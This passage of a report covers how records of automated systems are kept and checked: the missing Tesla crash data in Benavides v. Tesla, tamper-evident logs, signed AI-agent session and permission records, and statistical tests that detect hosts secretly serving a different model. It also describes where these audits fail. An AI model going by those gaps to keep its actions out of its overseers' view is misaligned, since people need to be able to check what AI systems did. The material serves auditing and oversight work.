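Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined because it considered requirements such as third-party checks or "cryptographic audit ledgers" outside the scope of a reporting order, and thought verification would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh. The agency compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, and can open its own investigation.

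The delay is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but a weaker objection to having cars store records in a form that investigators could verify later. NHTSA is right, though, that requiring such records would need a different kind of rule.

The reports are also a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. NHTSA describes them as an early-warning system and does not collect the total distance each company's vehicles travel. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will probably also learn of more crashes than one whose cars do not.

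### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee said he had been using Autopilot.

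Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and wanted the "snapshot", the package of data that a Tesla's computer normally compiles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla can use it to produce a video showing what the car's systems detected and how they responded. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes how the snapshot went missing.

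*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and that Tesla's system confirmed receipt. The car then marked the copy on its Autopilot computer for deletion, which was standard practice. The Florida Highway Patrol kept that computer and the unit behind the car's central screen.

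About two months after the crash, a Highway Patrol investigator took both units to a Tesla service centre. He later testified that a technician had told him the data was corrupted. The technician said that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla found diagnostic logs and video from the forward-facing camera, but said it could not find a snapshot under the identifiers for the car's computer or the trip. It concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court it had no log data other than what it had already handed over.

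In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected because turning it on could trigger a software update and put the evidence at risk. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it in 2019.

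Tesla then acknowledged that it had the data all along. It called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence, and offered to pay the plaintiffs' resulting costs. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" and told jurors that Tesla had no reason to hide data that helped its case.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it, and of misrepresenting whether Autopilot was on before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from Tesla's side that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in Tesla's central database. According to Law360, David Shoemaker, who manages the Autopilot team, thought someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but could not say how or why.

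Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data. She ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it.

The recovered data included much more than the driving mode. A video that the plaintiffs' side made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them at 62 mph. Smith argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending.

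In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Post that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant and asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026.

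Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. On 9 July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed a brief supporting the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of the three states also filed in support of Tesla, and asked the court to reduce the punitive damages if it does not overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the case as pending and links to a brief supporting Tesla.

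As in the Williamsburg truck crash, the investigation depended on a copy of the data outside the company's control. The police had kept the Autopilot computer without realising what was on it, so the plaintiffs could check Tesla's statement that no snapshot existed. Otherwise, they would have gone to trial without the data.

With a DSSAD, investigators could have read the changes of control through the diagnostic port soon after the crash, without depending on Tesla's search of its servers. But Regulation 157 does not require the recorder to store video or what the sensors detected, and it would not have applied to a Level 2 system like Autopilot.

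Better security could also make this kind of recovery harder. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla had tightened control over crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today. Locking the data can protect it from tampering by the owner or a thief, but if only the manufacturer has the key, investigators again have to rely on the manufacturer, so Regulation 157's requirement for standard access matters as much here as its requirement for protection.

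### Control, software version and approval

A complete and accurate mode record shows when the automation took control and when it gave control up, but it doesn't determine who was at fault. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because a driver must stay in control whether or not Autopilot is on, but the jury assigned the company a third of the responsibility.

The record alone also cannot show whether the car was running approved software. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer can use a number called the R157SWIN to identify the software relevant to approval. The approval documents contain this number, so an investigator can compare it with the number linked to an event. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer must declare the relevant software versions to the approval authority and explain how to read them.

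In the US, the crash report form has a field for the version of the automation, but the manufacturer can ask NHTSA to keep that field confidential. Someone using the public data may therefore learn that the automation was engaged but not which version.

Even a matching R157SWIN is limited evidence, because the manufacturer defines the number and Regulation 157 does not require a hash of the software in each entry. If the manufacturer installed altered software under the old number, or an update failed without changing the number, the entry would still match the approval documents. To detect the difference, an investigator would need to compare the software in the car at the time of the crash with a trusted copy of the approved version.

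## How can a log be kept so that its keeper cannot quietly rewrite it?

A tachograph keeps its record in a sealed device, but an AI agent's log is usually an ordinary file on the deployer's own servers. The bank in the invoice example could therefore edit the 14:03 entry and sign the log again.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from altering or destroying records it holds. They try instead to make sure somebody notices any tampering, which requires an outsider to hold a short summary of the log.

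### A chain of hashes

A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones. The logging software hashes the first entry to make the first link. It makes each later link by hashing the previous link together with the new entry's hash.

Suppose the bank's log has a million entries and the 14:03 payment is number 400,000. Changing one word of that entry changes link 400,000, which changes link 400,001, and so on to the end. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect. Anyone who kept a copy of the original last link can see that the log's last link no longer matches it.

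Without such a copy, the chain offers no protection, because the bank can recalculate all the later links. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) measured an ordinary server hashing and signing about 35,000 audit records a second on a single processor core. At that rate, the bank could redo the last 600,000 entries in about 17 seconds.

### Time stamps from outside

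*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of a laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, so it is hard to add or remove one without leaving signs, and a notary can stamp it regularly. A digital file can be changed without leaving any such physical signs.

The simplest substitute is to deposit a copy of each document with a service that records the date. But the service could then read every document, would have to store them all, and might lose some. Haber and Stornetta proposed sending only the document's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a receipt. The bank could time-stamp its payment entry this way without revealing the account number, and the service would not have to store anything.

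A dishonest service could still backdate a receipt for the bank. Haber and Stornetta prevent this by linking the receipts of different customers. Each receipt has a sequence number and includes the hash from the receipt before it. Suppose the bank gets receipt 5,001 at 14:03 and a hospital gets receipt 5,002 a few seconds later. The hospital's receipt contains the hash of the bank's original entry. If the bank and the service produce a false receipt 5,001 at 16:00, its hash will not match the one in the hospital's receipt.

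The service also has to tell each customer who received the next receipt, so an investigator would know to ask the hospital. A more suspicious investigator could then ask the holder of receipt 5,003, and so on. The only remaining way to forge a record is to fake a run of receipts so long that the investigator gives up. Because the scheme depends on customers keeping their receipts, Haber and Stornetta also describe a version that links each receipt to several others, in case some are lost.

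Their alternative scheme needs no central service. The document's hash unpredictably determines which other users must sign and date it. A forger would have to find a hash that selects only accomplices. If half of all users were accomplices and the scheme required 80 signatures, finding one would take about a million billion billion attempts on average.

A time stamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but the document may be older. To rule that out, the stamping has to be part of the event itself, and Haber and Stornetta suggest financial transactions as one use. If the bank stamps each entry as the agent sends the payment, nobody has time to make the entry look better. If it stamps the whole day's log at midnight, its staff, who have a reason to change the 14:03 entry from 16:00 onwards, have almost ten hours in which they can change it.

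Stamping more often costs more. Kao, whose employer, Codebat Technologies, has deployed such systems, suggests registering high-stakes decisions individually with an outside log and routine ones in batches, which can cut the cost of registration by a factor of 10 to 100. The bank would have to decide in advance which payments count as routine.

### Proving one entry in a million

A hash chain is slow to check. If the regulator has only the last link and wants to verify entry 400,000, the bank must also supply the hashes of all 600,000 later entries. At 32 bytes each, they total about 19 megabytes, and the regulator has to process every hash.

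A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. The root is 32 bytes long however many entries there are. A million entries take 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes and 2^20 is 1,048,576.

To check the payment entry, the regulator first hashes it. The bank supplies the hash of the neighbouring entry, and the regulator combines the two into a hash that covers both entries. The bank's next hash covers the neighbouring pair, so combining it with the previous result gives a hash that covers four entries. The number covered keeps doubling until it reaches 524,288 after 19 steps, and the twentieth hash from the bank adds the rest of the log.

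The bank has therefore supplied 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. If the final result matches the root that an outsider stored earlier, the entry was in the log, in exactly this form, when the bank handed over that root. If the bank has since changed "approval off" to "approval on", the regulator's first hash will differ, so the final result will not match.

A tree's proofs are smaller than a hash chain's, and the difference grows with the log. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the proof at 3 kilobytes for their tree and 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

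An outsider can also use the tree to check that the keeper has only added entries to the log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which an outsider stores the root when the log has four entries and receives a new root when it has seven. The keeper needs to supply only one more hash, which covers entries five to seven, and the outsider combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. For a log of a million entries, this kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes.

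A log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it undetected, however well the log is structured. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and the people who submit entries must pass the signed roots they receive to auditors immediately, before the keeper can persuade them to go along with a change.

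### Catching a keeper who shows two logs

The bank could also keep two logs, giving its auditor one that records approval as off and the regulator one that records it as on. Each log would have a valid root and valid proofs. The auditor and the regulator would find out only by comparing what they had received.

Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging website certificates, has the same problem on a much larger scale. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certification authority. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs built as Merkle trees. Anyone, including a website's owner, can monitor the logs for certificates the owner did not request.

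A dishonest log operator could show the victim's browser a version of the log that includes an impostor's certificate and show the website owner a version that omits it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can miss this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms are available.

Crosby and Wallach describe two ways to detect a keeper who shows different logs to different people. Observers can share the signed roots they have received and compare them, or the keeper can publish each root where everyone will see the same one. If two roots come from conflicting logs, the keeper cannot prove that one log extends the other, and its signatures on both roots are evidence against it.

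This works best when many people have a reason to check the log. Every website owner has an interest in the certificate logs, but few people outside a bank would have reason to watch a log of its supplier payments.

### False entries and missing ones

These methods show that an entry has not changed since the keeper committed to it, but like signatures they can't show that it was true. The carrier in the Williamsburg crash had invented a co-driver, and a Merkle tree would have preserved that false entry. If an outsider had held the root, though, the tree would have revealed that somebody later changed the licence number, even without the earlier copy the NTSB happened to have.

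A keeper can also gain by leaving out an entry (*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, 2019). The published remedies all depend on someone other than the keeper having a trace of the missing entry.

Numbered receipts help if the bank stamped an entry and later wants to hide it. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the hospital's receipt identifies the bank as the previous customer and contains the hash of what the bank stamped. The bank can refuse to produce the entry but can't plausibly deny that it existed.

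Certificate Transparency uses receipts in a similar way. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide that proof, the timestamp is evidence that the log has not worked properly.

A receipt doesn't help if nobody submitted the entry. Certificate Transparency is intended to solve this by having browsers eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log. But an AI agent's payment goes through whether or not the bank has logged it.

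*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls should keep records too. The payment system would record the 14:03 order as it arrived, whatever the agent or the bank reported. A shared identifier would link that record to the bank's entries, so a payment with no matching entry would stand out. Inspectors already check tachographs against motorway tolls and number-plate cameras in much the same way.

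Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this approach fails if the outside service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude. It is also weaker for actions that involve only the bank's own systems. If the agent edits a file on the bank's server, the bank probably runs every system that could have recorded the edit.

### Signed model files

In April 2025 Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) library for signing AI models. The signature lets a user confirm that a model's files are exactly the ones its developer signed. The library supports Sigstore, a set of tools that links a signature to the developer's login identity, so the developer does not have to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log.

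Anyone with the files and the signature can run the check, which suits models with published weights. Customers of a closed model never receive the files, so in the bank's case only the developer and the host could run it. The signature also covers only the files, not the answers, so a host could verify the right model in the morning and have a different one loaded at 14:03.

Google says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the systems used to train the model. It also says Sigstore's public log makes it impossible to show different users different versions. Laurie and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is true only if people compare what they see in the log.

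### Signed records of what an agent did

Kao's records, first described in November 2025, are for AI used in regulated work such as clinical trials. Each record has a signature and a fixed number of fields, typically 8 to 12. Each field contains the hash of one aspect of an event, such as the input, the output, the model version or the policy in force. All records are the same length because length can reveal information. In a hospital's log, for example, an unusually long record might indicate a medical image.

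Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but to check what happened, they need the event's original details so they can hash them again and compare the hashes. An auditor who receives only the records can't work out which model ran.

Kao proves that forging a record would require breaking either the hash function or the signature scheme. But the proof assumes that the forger lacks the signing key. The bank has this key, so the regulator would still need a copy of a root or link kept outside the bank. Kao leaves others to decide how to manage keys and turn events into fields, and warns that poor choices could compromise privacy. For example, if a field contained only the hash of "approval on" or "approval off", anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matched.

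*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a more detailed format. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The format covers an agent's whole session: messages, tool calls and their results, system events, and the model's reasoning where the provider reveals it. The software signs the record at the end of the session or at set checkpoints, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

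The record identifies the model by the provider's name for it, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". A dated name is more precise than the one on the bank's bill, but it is not a hash of the weights, so it would not reveal an altered copy. The format has no dedicated fields for temperature or numerical precision, though users can add their own.

The format's draft warns that a valid signature does not guarantee true contents, and that an agent controlling its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The signer also supplies the timestamps, so the draft recommends having an outside service confirm them. Slides for an IETF meeting claimed more than the draft does, advertising the format as "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

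The first version of Birkholz and colleagues' draft, from February 2026, listed rules that explicitly require organisations to protect logs from tampering. The list included the payment card industry's security standard and the US government's programme for approving cloud services, but no provision of the EU AI Act. That fits Article 12, which leaves the protection of logs to each company.

### Signatures from the model provider

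Anthropic and Google attach their own signatures to some of their models' output. When a model reasons before calling a tool, the customer's software later returns that reasoning with the tool's result so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic signs the reasoning, and Google's "thought signatures" can also accompany the tool call itself. These signatures help each provider confirm that its model produced the material it gets back.

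A customer can store these signatures but can't verify them independently, so the bank's regulator would need the provider's help. The signatures also don't show which weights or settings the provider used, or whether a clerk approved the call. Birkholz and colleagues include a field for encrypted reasoning in their format, so the bank could preserve the reasoning for an investigator even if the bank couldn't read it.

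### Permissions and approvals

The provider usually can't tell whether approval was on. To make a payment, the model writes a tool call requesting it and stops. The bank's software then either shows the request to a clerk or passes it straight to the payment system, depending on the approval mode, and sends the result back to the model. The provider sees "payment sent" in both cases, unless the bank chooses to include the approval in its message. The record of the mode therefore has to come from the bank's software.

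Birkholz and colleagues offer two ways to record the mode. A session can have an optional label, such as "interactive" (a person is involved) or "autonomous". The draft describes this label as informative only, and one label can't describe a session in which the mode changes. The software can record a change as a dated "permission-change" event, but each vendor decides what information the event contains.

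In Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal, whenever an agent's permissions change, the software would record the old permissions, the new ones, what triggered the change and who was responsible. In their example, an agent that could only read a calendar gains the ability to write to it when the user approves. An auditor can go through these records in order and work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

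Suppose a supervisor at the bank switched off approval for small payments at 13:50. The regulator could use a record of that change to work out whether approval was on at 14:03, even if the software recorded nothing about approval when the payment was made. As with the recorder in automated cars, the investigator infers the mode from the last recorded change, so one missing record could lead to the wrong answer.

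Separate records would cover individual approvals and refusals, and cases in which the agent should have asked a person but did not. Kühlewind and Birkholz say these records are necessary because an ordinary log might, for example, show "payment executed" with no link to whoever authorised it.

The design also covers agents that pass work to other agents. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each agent records the authority and instructions it passed on, the user can find out which one made the mistake and whom to ask for a refund.

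Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to sign these records and register them with a public log. They also allow an option that takes fewer resources, in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with, but they acknowledge that this requires more trust in the companies running the agents.

Sharing records creates privacy risks. Even an entry that is only a hash reveals that something happened at a particular time, and the identifiers that connect records can let someone trace a person's activity across several services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting those identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them. Crosby and Wallach show how a keeper can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which makes it easier to comply with legal limits on how long a company may keep personal data.

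The IETF has not adopted any of this as a standard. In May 2026 Kühlewind requested a meeting to set up a working group on auditing agents, but the request was marked as declined on 6 July (document history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The architecture draft continued as a proposal by its two authors. Its September version still uses placeholder names for the fields and expires in March 2027 unless they update it.

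## Can an outsider tell from the answers which model gave them?

A signed log can preserve the model name that a host reported, but the host may have run something else. An outsider without access to the host's servers can check by sending requests to the service and comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. These tests cost very little, and they have exposed services that did not match the model they advertised. Most need hundreds of answers, so they are much better at checking a service than at identifying the model behind a single payment.

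### Names and writing style

Asking a model what it is proves little, because it can't inspect its own weights and an operator can use the system prompt to make it give another name. A quantized copy will normally give the same name as the original because it had the same training.

An auditor can also train a program called a text classifier on example answers to identify which model wrote a new one. This can work for unrelated models, whose phrasing differs. But when Cai and colleagues used classifiers to tell models from their own quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Quantization barely changes the style of any one answer. It slightly changes how often the model chooses one word over another, which is visible only across many answers.

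### False alarms and power

Auditors use a hypothesis test. They start by assuming that the service's answers follow the same probabilities as the reference model's, which is called the null hypothesis. They then calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If the p-value is below a limit they set in advance, usually 5%, they flag the service.

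The false-alarm rate is how often an audit flags an honest service, and power is how often it flags a service that has substituted another model. A test that never flags anything has no false alarms but also no power, so either figure alone is not very informative.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test. It repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern differs between models. Suppose that of 1,000 answers from a trusted service, 600 are 7, 300 are 3 and 100 are something else. Of 50 answers from a suspect service, 20 are 7, 20 are 3 and 10 are something else. If both services ran the same model, the suspect's expected counts would be about 30, 15 and 5. A chi-squared test squares the gap between each observed and expected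 count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.9%, so the auditor would flag the service.

With a 5% limit on false positives, a regulator that audited 100 honest services would flag about five of them. A single flag is a good reason to repeat the test and ask the provider for an explanation, but a poor basis for a fine.

### Comparing two sets of answers

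*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the two-sample approach to auditing language models. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy of the model, then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their characters match. If the service runs the reference model, its answers should match the reference answers about as much as the reference answers match each other.

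The test adds the average agreement within the first set to the average agreement within the second, then subtracts twice the average agreement between the sets. If answers match at an average of 12 positions within each set and 9 between them, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Two sets from the same model should give a result near zero. The auditor can see how large a result chance can produce by repeatedly mixing the two sets, splitting them at random and recalculating.

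In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against altered copies of open models, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each an address where a company serves one model) that nine companies ran for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published.

All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did several of Amazon Bedrock's. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The outputs of one Perplexity endpoint differed from those of the real Llama-3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could alter the outputs. The paper states that Liang co-founded Together AI and that none of the providers saw the research before publication.

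A failed test did not show what the provider had changed or whether the change was deliberate. The references were Meta's weights at full and 16-bit precision, so an 8-bit copy, a bug in the sampling code or a different model could each have caused the failure.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not sell them. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

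To check the methods, they also set up six endpoints of their own, three that served the claimed model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

Fingerprinting can identify a model correctly but miss a more important problem with how it is served. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model's fingerprint, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The resellers must have served the model differently in some way, but the fingerprint could not show how.

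### Honest services also differ

A two-sample test compares the service's answers with those of a reference model running under particular settings. Honest providers choose their own settings, often without documenting them. They may limit which tokens the model can pick, add a default system prompt, or penalize repetition.

A trivial difference can cause a false alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, probably because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, so the characters no longer lined up with the reference. When they put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

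Zhu and colleagues propose a test that is less sensitive to formatting. It scores one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy by how highly the local copy ranks the words in each, then finds where the service's answer falls in the order. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. The test flagged the Mistral service in 19% of trials without correction for the missing space. But neither it nor the older test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models they tried.

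Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or system prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under larger changes, such as a system prompt that gave it a persona.

A regulator might want to know about those changes too, since the settings affect what an agent does. But an auditor who reported a substituted model when the provider had only added a system prompt would be making a false accusation. The auditor can widen the null hypothesis to cover many honest configurations, but the test must then tolerate larger differences and may no longer detect a substitute.

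### API-TAIL

In *API-TAIL*, a paper written for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to tolerate honest variation without losing so much power. Their test looks for partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They reason that a provider's settings shift all of its answers in the same direction, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very unusual.

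The auditor sends, for example, 200 different prompts and receives one answer to each. The auditor then feeds each answer through a local copy of the claimed model to find the probability the model would have given each token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect at each position and how much it should vary. The score for a whole answer is

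z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) ÷ √(total variance)

A score of 0 means the answer is about as surprising as the model's own answers usually are, and a score of 3 means it is three standard deviations more surprising.

Suppose the bank's agent copies a ten-digit account number, and for each digit the model gives the right one a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. With natural logarithms, a right digit has a surprisal of 0.05 and a wrong one 3.00. The expected total for ten digits is 1.99, with a standard deviation of 2.03. A number with one wrong digit has a total of 3.46, which gives it an unremarkable score of 0.7 standard deviations above the expected total. A number with three wrong digits scores 3.6.

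These scores depend on the temperature, which the auditor may not know. If the provider uses a lower temperature than the auditor assumed, nearly all the answers will contain fewer unlikely words than expected, and most scores will be negative. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up closest to zero. Fitting the temperature this way also corrects for much of the effect of other settings, such as repetition penalties. A few substituted answers change the fitted temperature very little. In one set of tests, replacing 10% of the answers raised it only from 0.50 to 0.57.

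The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor uses the local copy to generate answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of the simulated audits do not exceed, and the highest of these counts becomes the threshold. It was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

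Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary commercial endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and longer answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. This figure rests on the assumption that no endpoint was secretly substituting another model. The researchers judged the endpoints honest based on the providers' documentation and a brief check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting.

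To measure statistical power, the researchers mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. The table gives the share of audits that flagged the mixture when 10% of the answers came from a substitute model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
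| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test had at least 69% power in 13 of the 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, which is probably the hardest kind to notice. In one of these, the test detected nothing, and doubling the number of requests did not help. Even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release, power reached only 7%. The test did much better on the same release from another provider, so detection depends on both the substitute model and how the provider runs it.

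When Mei and colleagues calibrated the two older tests against the same range of configurations, neither detected any 10% substitution on short answers with 200 requests. They had to adapt both tests for the comparison, so it would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat it, but they did fix the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any answers.

The test's results depend heavily on which configurations the auditor counts as legitimate. When configurations with penalties were left out, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits on short answers. It also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on longer ones. The legitimate configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit copies, so the test is designed to allow some quantization. The bank's regulator, which wants to know the precision, would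 need a different test.

### Models whose weights are secret

API-TAIL and the test by Zhu and colleagues both need a local copy of the claimed model, so they can't check closed models such as Claude. Miao and colleagues instead use the developer's official service as the reference. They compared 16 open and closed models in 240 pairings, asking five questions 50 times each. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of those models cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus a one-off cost of up to 96 cents to collect reference answers.

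Miao and colleagues can also estimate which model a reseller has substituted and for what share of requests. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points. The calculation assumes that the share stays constant and that the auditor has reference answers from the substitute.

This would suit a bank that buys access through a reseller. If the bank buys directly from the developer, the official service is itself under suspicion, so the auditor has no independent reference to compare it with. The auditor could save some answers now and compare them with later ones, another use Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. That could show that the service had changed, but not whether the original answers came from the advertised model.

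*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs the provider's cooperation. Some services hide a model's full reasoning but show the user a short summary of it. An auditor would draw up a secret list of words for each registered model and train a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor would then count the listed words in a summary to check whether it matches the claimed model. The answer itself is not marked, and its quality hardly changed in the paper's experiments.

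The tests covered four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. With false alarms at 1%, the method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of summaries from the wrong model, depending on the subject. It detected more than 90% of summaries from 8-bit copies of three of the models, but only 4% to 45% from 8-bit copies of the smallest. Rewriting the summaries reduced average detection on maths problems to 79%.

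This is the only test here that judges a single response. If the bank had saved the summary that came with the 14:03 payment, an auditor could check it months later. But the host would have needed to register the model and use the add-on beforehand, and the result would apply only to the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish which model wrote the answer if the host produces the summary and the answer separately.

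### From a flagged service to one payment

If the bank's regulator runs API-TAIL on the host's service the next morning and the service fails, the regulator has evidence that some of that morning's 200 answers did not come from the claimed model in any of the expected configurations. But if the host sends one request in ten to a substitute at random, there is still only a 10% chance that the 14:03 request was one of them. If the service passes, the regulator can't rule out the kind of substitute that API-TAIL failed to detect.

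Scoring the payment order on its own would not help much. In the earlier example, an account number with one wrong digit scores 0.7, because the claimed model makes that mistake fairly often. A score above 3 would be more suspicious but not conclusive, since the threshold allows an honest service at least five such answers in 200. A payment order is also short and follows a fixed format, so many models would write nearly the same one.

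The service may have changed by the time anyone tests it. The routing error at Anthropic in 2025 was at its worst for a single hour. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified, four had shut down by the time the paper was finished and could no longer be audited. A bank could partly avoid this problem by auditing its host every week and keeping the results, which would show how the service was behaving around the time of the payment.

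All these audits also depend on the provider handling audit requests the same way as other customers' requests. If it doesn't, passing an audit is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. Miao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

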